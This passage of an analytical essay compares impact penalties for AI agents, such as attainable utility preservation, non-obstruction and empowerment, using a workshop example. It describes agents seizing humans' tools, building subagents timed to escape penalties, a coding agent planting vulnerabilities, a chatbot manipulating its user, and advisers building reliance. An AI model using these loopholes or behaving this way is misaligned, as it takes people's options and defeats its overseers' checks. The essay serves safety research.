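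Their remedy is to compare acting and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout, measuring attainable utility at the end of both. By then the agent that did nothing has been switched off, so the comparison captures the full difference. This works because the chance to disable the switch expires. If a chance to steal never expires, it remains however long the agent waits, so the agent's attainable utility for goal 2 is still 0.9 and the penalty for taking tool 2 stays small.

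### Letting size do the work

However, a penalty may not have to recognize theft if the acts people most need to prevent also increase an agent's power the most. The designer could then set λ high enough to deter catastrophes while still allowing useful work.

Turner proved some theorems about when this would succeed. Give each plan a score between 0 and 1 for how well it does the task, and an impact, which is its total penalty before multiplying by λ. The agent picks the plan with the highest value of score − λ × impact. If λ is large enough, it does nothing. As λ falls, costlier plans become worthwhile, and a plan B overtakes a cheaper, lower-scoring plan A once

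λ < (score of B − score of A) / (impact of B − impact of A)

Suppose every reasonable plan has an impact of at most 1, one of them scores 0.3 more than doing nothing, and every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least 10. The reasonable plan beats doing nothing once λ falls below 0.3, if not before. A catastrophic plan can score at most 1 more than doing nothing, so it can't win until λ falls below 0.1. A designer who starts with a large λ and lowers it slowly would therefore see useful work while λ was still about three times the level at which a catastrophe becomes possible, or higher. Turner's general result gives the same margin whenever catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of reasonable plans and the reasonable plans' scores differ by at least 0.3.

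This approach is appealing because the designer needs to know only a few numbers and nothing about what the plans contain. Turner acknowledges that any estimate of the ten-to-one ratio would be informal. He also notes that the margin is relative, so a designer who starts with λ = 0.05 has already passed the safe range. He suggests starting with an allowance as small as the impact of making one paperclip.

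For modest tasks the ratio may well hold. Turner's example of a reasonable plan is for an agent in a paperclip factory to make production slightly more efficient, instead of building many more factories or copying itself. But in the workshop the ratio of the seizure's impact to the shared invention's is 1, and it can easily be lower. Imagine a larger workshop in which the agent could invent twenty new tools and share them all, or steal a single tool from the human. If every goal is on the list and each chance must be taken now or lost, the invention has an impact of 20 and the theft has an impact of 1. If each would improve the task by 1, λ must be below 0.05 to permit the invention and above 1 to block the theft. No λ does both unless the invention is worth more than twenty times as much to the task as the theft.

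Turner could fairly answer that stealing one tool isn't a catastrophe, and that he never claimed his criterion would stop it. The penalty's effect on inventions is harder to defend, because a λ strict enough to stop a takeover may also stop the widely applicable algorithms that Turner himself listed as high-impact. Used this way, the penalty allows small inventions and small thefts and blocks large ones of either kind. That could be useful in an emergency, but the designer loses the most valuable inventions.

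The size of the penalty also depends on how the agent divides up its work. Suppose the agent has only tool 4, and twenty chances to steal a tool come up one at a time, each unforeseen and each lost if the agent doesn't take it. The penalty for the first theft is 1 divided by a scale of 1. The agent can then attain two goals even if it does nothing, so the scale rises to 2 and the penalty for the second theft is 1/2. The third is 1/3, and so on. The twenty penalties add up to about 3.6, while taking the same tools all at once would incur a penalty of 20. Stealing twenty tools gradually is therefore penalized less than twice as much as the original seizure of two. If the designer fixed the scale at its starting value, the total for the twenty thefts would also be 20, but twenty inventions would receive the same penalty.

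### Charging only for ability at the agent's own task

In 2020 Turner proposed a variant that changes most of the formula. He drops the separate auxiliary goals and measures only the agent's ability at its own task. He reasons that an agent gains power in order to do better at its task, so the gain must show up as greater ability at that task. If the penalty used any other goal, a clever agent might find a way to become much better at its task without changing its measured ability at that goal.

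The variant charges only for increases, ignores reward that the agent collects at once, and has a new scale:

charge(s, a) = λ × max( E[V(sₐ)] − E[V(s∅)], 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q(s, ∅) )

V is the total discounted task reward the agent could get from a state if it acted as well as possible, sₐ is the state after action a, and s∅ is the state after doing nothing. The numerator is how much better placed the agent is for the future after taking action a than after doing nothing. The denominator is what it would give up by doing nothing for one step. If the denominator is 0, doing nothing is the best choice, so the agent does nothing.

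Turner had two reasons for the new scale. The old one shrinks the penalty as the agent grows more powerful, which is why the gradual thief was penalized less. He also suspected that the last gains in ability are the dangerous ones. He thought an agent might go from 0.5 to 0.9 of the best possible result by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but that going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power from people. This comes close to inferring the source of a gain from its size. That inference would work if agents ran out of useful inventions before opportunities to steal, but I see no general reason to expect that order.

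The new scale solves the problem of the open opportunity. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 per step at its task and would get 3 per step with two more tools, which it can get at any time. With γ = 0.9, having the tools is worth 30. Being one step away from them is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, so getting them now improves the agent's position by 2. Doing nothing for a step is worth 1 + 0.9 × 28 = 26.2, which is 1.8 less than the 28 it could have. The penalty is therefore 2/1.8 times λ, or about 1.1λ, and is no longer close to zero.

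But the penalty no longer depends on how much power the agent gains. If the tools raised the agent's earnings to 100 per step instead of 3, its position would improve by 99 and the denominator would be 89.1, so the penalty would again be about 1.1 times λ. Whenever the best available act brings its reward only later, the penalty is λ/γ, however large the gain. One enormous gain in power is penalized as much as one small gain, and twenty successive gains are penalized about twenty times as much. The formula therefore favours gaining power all at once, whereas the old one favoured gaining it gradually.

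The penalty for the small theft also depends on whether the large invention is available. Suppose both chances disappear unless the agent takes them now, and that the theft would raise earnings from 1 to 3 per step while the invention would raise them to 100. If the theft is the only chance on offer, its penalty is 1.1 times λ. If the invention is on offer as well, doing nothing gives up so much that the penalty for the theft is only about 0.02 times λ, even though the human loses the same tools.

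The variant also doesn't penalize a theft that brings immediate reward. An agent whose task is to make money could take tools 2 and 3, sell them on the spot, and be no better placed afterwards. Turner deliberately left immediate reward out of the penalty so that an agent could do its task, and he credits Evan Hubinger with pointing out that this is safe only if pursuing immediate reward is safe. On AXRP the following year, Turner still thought there was a chance that some measure of an agent's ability to achieve its main goal would work, but he leaned toward thinking there was no clean way to do it by maximizing a utility function.

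### Power held by another machine

Every version so far measures what one agent can do. Stuart Armstrong objected that the agent could build a subagent and give it the power instead. The subagent pursues the original agent's task and also restrains the original agent, whose measured ability therefore never rises. The original agent can then attain about as much by doing nothing as by taking any other action, so the penalty stays at zero however powerful the subagent becomes.

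In the workshop, the agent might build a helper that takes tools 2 and 3 from the human and refuses to let the agent use them. The agent can still attain only goal 4, so it receives no penalty, even though the human can now attain one goal instead of three. The agent would also receive no penalty for building a helper that invented tools 5 and 6 and gave them only to the human.

Armstrong described how the agent could build the subagent without being penalized, even though having a powerful subagent helps with its task. The agent designs the subagent so that, if it is ready on time, it makes the agent wait one turn before starting work, and if it is ready one turn late, it starts at once. Continuing construction then has the same expected value as doing nothing for a turn, so it incurs no penalty.

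Turner largely accepted the general objection that AUP fails if an agent can put arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions. He didn't think it was fatal, because earlier supposedly fatal problems had turned out to be design choices he could change. He seems right that one awkward schedule isn't reason enough to reject the approach. But the helper in the workshop takes two tools from the human, and no refinement in measuring the original agent's options will show that the helper has them.

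### Who sets the strength

Even if a penalty has a safe setting, someone has to keep it there. On AXRP, Turner compared the setting to a knob for how much impact an AI may have, and said he expected firms to turn it too far. Competition would push each firm to allow its system slightly more impact than its rivals allowed theirs, and because firms would decide separately, the least cautious would determine the risk for everyone. This was one reason he had become less hopeful about impact measures for very capable systems. Penalizing invention adds to the pressure, because a firm that wants a larger invention from its agent has to lower λ, which also reduces the penalty for theft.

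Recent work has kept the AUP penalty and changed how the designer sets its strength. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces a single trade-off with a strict ranking of five utilities: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having low impact, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a real loss on the others.

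The low-impact term averages, over a set of auxiliary utilities, the absolute difference between what the agent expects after acting and what it would expect after doing nothing. It still penalizes both gains and losses. If the auxiliaries were the agent's ability to attain each of the six workshop goals, all five acts would score 2/6, and the agent would refuse all five however useful they were. If the auxiliaries concerned only the off switch and the agent's own values, both among Nayebi's examples, all five would presumably score 0. Nayebi treats the first result as an advantage and says that "accumulating options is also suboptimal" for such an agent.

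The ranking usefully gives the off switch its own term, so the low-impact term no longer has to penalize every gain to protect the switch. A designer could therefore relax the penalty on other gains, though Nayebi doesn't. He does allow for a version that ignores changes below some margin. With a margin of 0.2, that version would penalize seizing two tools at once but not two separate thefts of one tool each, which count as 1/6 apiece. The agent also waits for a human to approve its actions, so the penalty wouldn't be the only safeguard.

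Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let experience set λ. They also replace the agent's attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models. The penalty for an action is the sum, over the overseers, of the absolute difference between the action's score and the score of a cautious default action. After each decision, λ changes by a rule:

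new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

Here the loss is between 0 and 1 and represents the harm that the last action did, the target is the average loss that the designer will tolerate, and η controls how fast λ changes. The agent becomes more cautious after harm above the target and less cautious after harmless decisions. Under assumptions that include a default action that never does harm, the average loss can exceed the target only by an amount that shrinks as the number of decisions grows.

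Overseers could in principle recognize a theft, which isn't possible from attainable utilities. But the penalty still ignores whether they rate an act above or below doing nothing. If an overseer rates doing nothing at 5, the seizure at 1 and the shared invention at 9, both acts get a penalty of 4. Scores that measure only how suspicious an action looks would avoid this, as long as the default action looks the least suspicious.

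Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software problems. A coding agent wrote three patches for each, and about half the time it had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough one. With a target of 5%, the system chose a sabotaged patch in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the most cautious patch solved 12.0%. Always choosing the most thorough one solved 29.0%, but 55.0% of those patches carried a vulnerability. Because of the penalty, the system rejected many honest thorough patches along with the sabotaged ones.

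Overman and Bayati's rule also adjusts in response to harm that has already happened, while Turner would start with a strict penalty and relax it until the agent did something useful. Overman and Bayati say that controlling a long-run average isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. An agent that seizes the means of correcting it needs to succeed only once, and raising λ afterwards won't recover those means.

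## Penalizing losses in other people's options

If an agent builds a helper that steals the human's tools, a penalty on the agent's own abilities misses the theft. A penalty based on what the human can do would register the loss no matter who ends up with the tools.

### Non-obstruction

Turner proposed a condition of this kind in 2020 and called it non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on doesn't lower the human's attainable utility for any goal in the set:

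V(G, on) ≥ V(G, off) for every goal G in the set

V(G, on) is the value the human can expect for goal G if the AI runs and the human does their best to achieve G. V(G, off) is the same quantity if the AI stays off. Turner suggests measuring both over some reasonable period, such as a year, and ignoring very small shortfalls. The set of goals must exclude those that every AI would frustrate, such as the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI.

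The AI doesn't need to know which goal the human has. In Turner's example, a person can choose between donuts and dogs while the AI is off. Once the AI is on, it chooses for them, and it can also choose pancakes. Always choosing donuts would obstruct everyone who prefers dogs, while always choosing pancakes would obstruct everyone who prefers donuts or dogs to pancakes. An AI that added pancakes to the options and left the choice to the person would obstruct nobody.

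Non-obstruction is stricter than a rule against lowering the human's power. Power is an average over goals, so if attainable utility doesn't fall for any goal, power can't fall, whatever weights we give the goals. However, power can rise even when attainable utility falls for some goal. The displacing invention increases the number of goals the human can attain from three to four, which raises their power if all goals count equally, but it obstructs goal 1.

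To turn the condition into a penalty, we can add up the human's losses and count every gain as zero:

penalty = Σ max( V(G, off) − V(G, on), 0 )

Like relative reachability, this penalty is one-sided, but it measures the human's abilities instead of the agent's. The table applies it to the workshop, using the tools the human holds today as the baseline for each act.

| What the agent does | Goals the human gains | Goals the human loses | Penalty |
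|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | none | 2, 3 | 2 |
| Shared invention | 5, 6 | none | 0 |
| Withheld invention | none | none | 0 |
| Displacing invention | 5, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Pre-emptive invention | none | none | 0 |

If each act would improve the agent's task performance by 1, any λ above 0.5 blocks the seizure, but no λ blocks the shared invention, however large it is. Sharing twenty new tools incurs no penalty and stealing one incurs a penalty of 1, so a λ above 1 permits the sharing and blocks the theft. Attainable utility preservation couldn't do this when both acts improved task performance equally.

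Because the new penalty measures what the human loses, it also handles cases that the earlier measures got wrong. When the agent breaks its own tool 4 and the human's tool 1, the penalty is 1, whereas the competitive part was 0. The penalty is 0 when the agent builds its own copy of tool 2, which looked like a theft under the shorter list of goals. Being able to steal the tools at any time doesn't reduce the agent's penalty for doing so, because the comparison is with an AI that stays off and never takes them.

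The displacing invention is harder to judge. A λ between 0.5 and 1 blocks the seizure but permits the invention, and a higher λ blocks both. A strict non-obstruction rule forbids the invention, even though the human would have one more attainable goal than before.

*Be Considerate* (2021) describes a reward that could do a similar job. In reinforcement learning, an option is a course of action that can begin only in certain states, much as drilling can begin only when a drill is at hand. The acting agent gets extra reward based on how many listed options can still begin once it has finished. If the list contains the options that were available when the agent started, the extra reward encourages it to preserve other agents' capabilities. With the human's three tools on the list, the seizure would cut the count from three to one, but only if the list records whose options they are. Otherwise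 tools 2 and 3 would still count, because the thief can use them. *Be Considerate* mentions a variant that makes this distinction.

Turner penalized gains in the agent's power partly as an early warning, which is lost when the penalty measures the human's options instead. The withheld invention incurs no penalty, and neither would three hundred tools that the agent made and kept, as long as the human could still do everything they could do before. A penalty computed over one year would also miss a takeover planned for the year after. The designer also has to predict what people could achieve, for goals they may not have.

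### Modelling what people could do

For that prediction, Turner's definition uses a human policy function, which takes a goal and returns the plan the human would follow to achieve it. In the workshop the function is trivial, because the plan for goal 2 is to use tool 2. Outside the workshop it has to include everything that matters about human ability, such as what people know, how well they plan and how they would react to the AI.

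Turner said on AXRP that a person's options are hard to list, and gave this as a reason to measure the robot's options instead. A robot's designers can usually list its commands, but a person who loses a drill might borrow one, hire a builder, learn another technique or complain to the robot's owner. Turner conceded that the robot's abilities are an imperfect substitute for the person's, since a robot might, for instance, be able to drink more coffee per minute than you can.

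Errors in the human policy function can make a theft look harmless, because the penalty is largest for a person who can use what they have and can't replace it. If the designer assumes that the human could replace any stolen tool by the next step, then with γ = 0.9 the human still has an attainable utility of 0.9 for each of goals 2 and 3 after the seizure. The penalty is then 0.2 instead of 2, and λ has to exceed 5 to block a theft that actually deprives the human of both tools permanently. Underestimating the human can also weaken the penalty. If the designer assumes that the human doesn't know how to use tool 3, the human's attainable utility for goal 3 is zero with or without the AI, and the agent can take tool 3 without penalty.

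One reader of Turner's proposal thought that the definition depended heavily on the human policy function. Another critic developed this into a dilemma. If the function assumes that people plan well, the AI can leave them in a position where only a very good plan succeeds. The critic compared this to an AI putting us on a knife-edge between chasms and blaming us for falling. In the workshop, the agent might lock tools 2 and 3 in a box with a combination that the human could deduce in principle. The policy given by the function would open the box, so the penalty would be zero even if the actual human never worked out the combination and was left without tools.

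If the function includes people's mistakes instead, the condition can protect those mistakes. In the critic's example, people can't yet tell two goals, P and Q, apart. Their current plan is very good for Q and does only 40% as well for P. The AI knows another plan that would do 99% as well for Q and much better for P. Anyone unsure which goal they had would want to hear about it. But if the AI expects people to switch plans once they know, telling them would lower their attainable utility for Q by 1%. Non-obstruction forbids that, so an AI that followed the rule strictly would have a reason not to tell them.

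Turner replied that he meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why we would want an AI that lets us correct it, not as a rule for choosing an AI's actions. He compared using it as a solution to using Kepler's laws to get to the moon. He also thought that people pursue the goals that matter to them reasonably well, and that if they didn't, a perfectly correctable AI wouldn't save them either. The reply is a fair defence of the concept, but it doesn't help a designer who wants a penalty, because a penalty needs actual numbers for what people could do.

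Turner and the critic eventually agreed that the second problem was real, and Turner suggested a margin. The AI might have to preserve, say, 98% of the human's attainable utility for each goal instead of all of it. The AI could then mention the better plan, since 99% is above the threshold. The margin would still catch the theft of a tool, which takes the human from 1 to 0. But small losses can add up. If the designer compares each act with the situation just before it, 35 acts that each remove 2% leave the human with less than half of their original attainable utility.

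### Obedience and vigilance

A designer might avoid needing the human policy function by finding a simpler property that guarantees non-obstruction. Turner suggested that people want correctable AI because it would be non-obstructive, and the AI researcher Michael Dennis suggested that being correctable might be the only way to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt (2023) formalized both suggestions in *Human Control* for the simplest kind of correction, a single request to shut down.

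In their model, the agent acts first, the human then decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the agent decides whether to comply. An agent is obedient if it shuts down whenever the human asks, even in situations that wouldn't normally arise. The shutdown has to cover any other agents it has created, so an agent can't pass its work to a helper and count as shut down. A human is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they could expect a better result from it than from letting the agent continue.

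Carey and Everitt define non-obstruction in terms of changes to the human's values and the resulting changes in behavior. An agent is non-obstructive for a list of such changes if, under each one, the human fares at least as well as if the agent were shut down. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures that the human is vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that leaves a vigilant human vigilant.

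One direction of the proof assumes a vigilant human and an obedient agent. Whenever shutting down would be better, the human asks for it and the agent complies. In all other cases continuing is at least as good as stopping, so the agent never does worse than shutdown overall. The other direction assumes that the agent sometimes disobeys or sometimes keeps the human from noticing a problem. Carey and Everitt can then construct values for which that one failure is bad enough to make the agent obstructive.

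This also rules out an agent that works out what is good for the human and ignores their instructions. In a running example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, with the result that it still shuts down exactly when shutdown is best for the user. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, they would expect −1 from this chatbot and 0 from having it shut down. An agent can serve our present values and still take away our ability to act on different ones.

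However, Carey and Everitt compare continuing with shutting down after the agent's first move, while Turner compares the AI with one that never ran. Suppose that in the workshop the agent first takes tools 2 and 3, and that shutting it down doesn't bring them back. The human can then attain only goal 1 whether the agent continues or not. The agent is obedient and the human has no reason to ask for shutdown, so by the theorem the seizure counts as non-obstructive.

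Carey and Everitt's third condition, caution, can catch this. An agent is cautious if the human could expect at least a neutral result from shutting it down. If we set the neutral level at what the human could attain with their original three tools, the seizure violates caution, because shutdown would leave them with only one. They prove that an agent meeting all three conditions gives the human at least the neutral level in expectation. They introduce caution to stop an agent from making itself indispensable, which non-obstruction alone permits.

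Indispensability is a problem for Turner's version too. Suppose the agent takes tools 2 and 3 but then does both jobs for the human on request. The human can still attain goals 1, 2 and 3, so the penalty on their losses is zero as long as the designer predicts that the agent will keep its offer open. But the agent now holds two tools the human used to hold, and the human needs its permission to attain goals they used to attain alone. Caution would count this as a loss, because the service ends when the agent shuts down.

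Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true values, and that a designer who had those values in usable form could simply tell the agent to maximize them. They hope other methods can come close enough to achieving both. For example, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the human, and attainable utility preservation might encourage caution by favouring small or reversible effects. But Carey and Everitt require vigilance to be certain, and they expect some existing methods to fall short of that.

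### An assistant, its user and a bystander

Empowerment offers a way to measure people's abilities without listing their goals or predicting how they would pursue each one. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, revised in 2026, uses it to test how often an assistant that helps one person reduces what another can do. The study defines a party's empowerment as the mutual information between its actions over the next H steps and the state at the end of them:

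E(s) = I(actions; state after H steps | current state s)

Mutual information measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. For example, a person in the middle of an open floor might be equally likely to step in any of four directions. If each step leads to a different square, knowing the step is enough to know exactly where they end up, and their empowerment over one step is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the directions, both of those steps leave the person standing still, and empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four, every step has the same result and empowerment is zero.

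The researchers add up each party's empowerment over an episode, giving later steps slightly less weight. The bystander's disempowerment is their total with the reference assistant minus their total with the trained one. In the experiments, the reference assistant chose its actions at random.

In the study's theorem, a harmful tradeoff is an action that raises the user's discounted total empowerment and lowers the bystander's, compared with the reference assistant. For example, closing off a passage is a harmful tradeoff if it reduces the number of places the bystander can reach and increases the user's empowerment. Whether the bystander loses overall depends on how often the assistant picks such actions, not just on whether they are available.

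To see how often this happens, the researchers generated 400 layouts of walls and boxes on a 5-by-5 grid. A user and a bystander each tried to reach a goal square, received a reward of 1 on arrival, and then got a new goal elsewhere. Boxes could block either of them. The assistant was there to help only the user, who started next to boxes that could trap them.

The researchers trained two kinds of assistants. One maximized the user's empowerment without knowing the user's goal, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither received a reward for the bystander's empowerment. The assistants had four levels of ability, with 100 layouts for each. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, with standard errors.

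| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% ± 5.0 | 49% ± 5.0 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% ± 5.0 | 61% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% ± 4.6 | 58% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% ± 4.4 | 96% ± 2.0 |

The difference between the two objectives is small enough to be chance in the first two rows, but not in the last two. The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects on the two kinds of assistant. The goal-inferring assistants disempowered the bystander in nearly every layout. In one layout with especially high disempowerment, the researchers found the assistant repeatedly freezing the bystander when it tried to move near the user.

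The researchers hypothesize that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. On this account, an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment had less reason to stop the movement, because the empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random. If the hypothesis is right, how an assistant models the people around it affects both what it does to them and what a penalty would record.

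Greater ability didn't always mean greater harm. When empowerment-maximizing assistants could move any box instead of only the boxes next to them, the rate fell from 56% to 31%. The researchers think that these assistants had more ways to help the user and so got in the bystander's way less often. The weaker ones sometimes blocked people with their own bodies. In one layout, an assistant that could push but not pull moved boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it for the rest of the episode. (In another layout the bystander began in a trap and the assistant left it there, which raises a question about the baseline.)

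One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the assistant's objective. The researchers tested this on a separate set of 110 layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering the goal. In 106 of these layouts, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. Across all 106, the bystander's reward rose and the user's reward fell.

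That result shows that protecting a bystander can leave the user worse off, but it doesn't measure the effect of a penalty on losses. Unlike such a penalty, a joint objective rewards the assistant for improving the bystander's position beyond where it started, which may take effort away from the user. It also allows the assistant to reduce the bystander's empowerment when the user gains more. With several bystanders, the researchers say, the joint objective may require the assistant to know more about each one's possible actions than is realistic, which is the same difficulty as Turner's.

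The experiments avoided this difficulty by using a very simple model of people. To estimate a person's empowerment, the program simulated three steps. It tried each of the person's possible first moves, had everyone move at random after that, and recorded where the person ended up. This is easy to compute on a small grid, but it leaves out planning. The assistant also moves at random in the simulation, so the estimate reflects how it has already changed the layout but not what it intends to do next.

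The assistant in these grids can only rearrange a fixed set of boxes on 25 squares or freeze the bystander. It can clear a path, but nobody can make anything new, such as a ladder that would let everyone climb over the boxes. The study is therefore good evidence that an assistant can capture options for its user without a hostile goal, but it provides no evidence about whether a penalty based on empowerment would permit invention.

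We can try the measure on the workshop instead. Suppose the human is equally likely to use any one of their tools or none, and that each choice has a visibly different result. With three tools they have four choices, so their empowerment is 2 bits. The seizure leaves two choices and reduces it to 1 bit, and the shared invention raises it to about 2.6. A penalty on falls in empowerment therefore gets both clear cases right. But the displacing invention raises empowerment to about 2.3 bits, so the penalty doesn't apply, and the human who cared about goal 1 gets no protection. Empowerment depends on how many outcomes a person can bring about, so losing one doesn't lower it if two others replace it.

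### The adviser's power and the human's loss

The bystander study applies the same measure to the user and the bystander. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that an AI's power and a human's loss of power need different measures. He considers an AI that can only give advice. It may do harm even though people can always ignore it, because people who get good advice tend to stop checking it. His example is a driver who asks for directions, finds that they are usually right, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone.

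He writes ε for the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after every message:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. At ε = 0 the adviser has no influence, and at ε = 1 it in effect acts through the person.

For the human, Oberman asks what they can still secure. Their power is the value they can guarantee for each goal, whatever the adviser says:

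W(G, ε) = max over the human's plans of ( min over the adviser's messages of the value for G )

There is one such number for every goal, and like Turner's condition, the measure doesn't average them. Oberman compares a wealthy person who is housebound with a poor one who can travel. Each can do things the other can't, so neither is simply more powerful. He measures the adviser's power by how far it could move events from the course they would take if the human acted alone, so an adviser that can only do damage still has power.

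He argues that a single measure for both parties would go wrong in one of two ways. If it counted the good outcomes that the pair could reach, it would credit the adviser with the human's own resourcefulness. If it counted only how much each message changes events, it would miss messages that change nothing yet but close off options later. For example, an adviser can build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway, and a penalty based on each message's immediate effect would then be zero.

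In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Alone, they would always choose the hard one. With an adviser at influence ε, they can guarantee only 1 − ε per round. The adviser earns approval for its answers, and it can give up 0.1 approval now to increase reliance, which brings more approval later. With η = 0.01, γ = 0.95 and no fading, an adviser whose memory resets every 15 rounds does best by never building reliance, but with a reset every 16 rounds it does best by building some. Without resets, Oberman's formula has the adviser building reliance for 64 rounds, by which time the person can guarantee only about 0.53 per round.

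In the model, greater influence provably never raises what the human can guarantee, if the adviser could recommend anything the human might do. But this again depends on how the human behaves. When the person in the model isn't following the advice, they act as if they hadn't read it. A real driver who hears an odd recommendation might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman notes that such a person can guarantee at least as much as the one in his model, so the model may overstate their loss. It also leaves out changes in what the person wants and the decline of skills they no longer practise.

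Measuring what the human can guarantee would solve the problem of the agent that takes two tools and then does both jobs on request. The agent could stop at any time, so the human can guarantee only goal 1, and the loss is 2 however reliable the service has been. But if the guarantee has to hold against everything the agent might do, it is already low before the agent does anything. If the agent is able to seize tools 2 and 3, the human can guarantee only goal 1 as soon as the agent is switched on, so the seizure itself adds no further loss. Oberman avoids this problem because his adviser can only talk. A designer whose agent can also act has to decide which of its possible acts the human's guarantee should cover.

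## Choosing the baseline: which options do others already hold?

Capture means taking what somebody already has, and the baseline of a penalty on human losses determines what counts as theirs. The comparison so far has been with an agent that does nothing, which could mean one that does nothing now, one that has done nothing since its first day, or one that never ran at all. Researchers have also used the state of the world on the first day and an AI that acts at random as baselines.

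Turner and colleagues note that each baseline rests on an assumption about how the world comes to suit people's goals. If we compare with the world on the first day, we assume that people had already arranged it to suit their goals. If we compare with a world in which the agent never acted, we assume that the world would have come to suit those goals without it. If we compare with doing nothing now, we assume that people keep adjusting the world in response to the agent's actions.

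The assumptions lead to quite different verdicts in the workshop. The table shows how many goals the human has lost, counting only tools in hand, at the end of the year (middle column) and just after the act (last column).

| What happens during the year | Compared with the first day | Compared with an agent that never acted | Compared with doing nothing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human wears out tool 1 by using it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
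| The human makes tool 5 in June and the agent steals it in July | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent gives the human tool 5, then takes it back | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent steals tool 1, which a burglar would have taken in December | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pre-emptive invention | 0 | 2 | 0 |

### The first day

If the baseline is the starting state, capture is the loss of any option people had when the agent started. This counts the original seizure as capture, but it also penalizes the agent for everything else that changes, such as the moving hands of a clock, an example from Turner and colleagues. The agent then has a reason to force the world back to how it was, whatever other people are trying to do with it, which Naiff and Goel call the interference problem. When the human wears out tool 1, the agent is penalized, so it would do better to hide the tool while it still works.

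This baseline also misses thefts of anything people have acquired since the first day. If the human makes tool 5 in June, the agent can steal it in July without penalty, because nobody had it in January. The longer the agent runs, the more of people's belongings the baseline fails to protect.

### A world in which the agent never acted

The obvious repair is to let the comparison world move on. Capture then means leaving people with less than they would have had by now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, build this into a reward for keeping future tasks achievable. They imagine a second agent that has done nothing for as long as the real one has been running. For each possible future task, both agents then set out to complete it, and the real agent gets its reward only once both have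 succeeded. When nothing is left to chance, the value of a task is

V = γ^max(n, n′)

where n is the number of steps the real agent needs and n′ the number the idle one needs. If n is 2, n′ is 5 and γ is 0.9, the value is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the real agent earns nothing extra for being quicker. If the idle agent could never complete the task, the value is zero whatever the real agent does. The agent therefore gains nothing by rescuing options that would have disappeared anyway.

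They tested this in a small simulated restaurant, where a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. Once eaten, the dish is no use for future tasks. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt in every episode, and with one it left the sushi alone. When a neural network estimated the values, adding the baseline reduced the average number of interferences per episode from 0.64 to 0.05.

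Penalising differences from the comparison world can lead an agent to undo the good it has done, which researchers call offsetting. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing things that people have thrown away by mistake. It saves a vase, collects the reward, and throws the vase away again, because in the comparison world the vase is gone. On AXRP, Filan gave the grimmer example of an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed, in order to keep the world the same.

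A penalty that counts only human losses removes the agent's reason to do this, because it doesn't penalize the survivors' extra years, which are a gain. But it doesn't protect the survivors. They would have died if the agent had never acted, so killing them after curing them doesn't count as a loss. The agent can likewise take back anything it has given people, such as tools 5 and 6, without penalty, however long they have relied on it.

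Krakovna and colleagues suggest relying on the task reward to prevent offsetting. If the robot earned its reward for as long as the vase was intact, rather than once for the rescue, it would have no reason to throw the vase away. That seems right for the vase, but for the cancer cure it depends on how the designer specifies the reward. A reward for every year without tumours would stop the agent from bringing the disease back, but not from killing the patients in some other way.

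### Doing nothing now

AUP avoids the problem by resetting the baseline at every step. Capture is then whatever people lose compared with what they would have if the agent did nothing at that step. Once the human has tool 5, the agent incurs a one-goal penalty for taking it back, the same as for any other theft. Taking back a cure from people who already have it also counts as capture.

But the baseline now includes the effects of the agent's own earlier actions. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break even if the agent then does nothing, so comparing later actions with inaction shows no loss. The usual remedy, which Turner and colleagues applied to the off switch, is to project the results of acting and of doing nothing several steps ahead before comparing them. The agent is then penalized when it lets go of the vase.

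Krakovna and colleagues use an example to show that this remedy isn't enough. An agent must open a door to go from a house to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it. Suppose one goal requires the vase, and every comparison looks far enough ahead to include the wind.

| What the agent does | Doing nothing now, losses only | Doing nothing now, gains and losses | Agent never acted |
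|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Closes the door | 1 | 2 | 0 |

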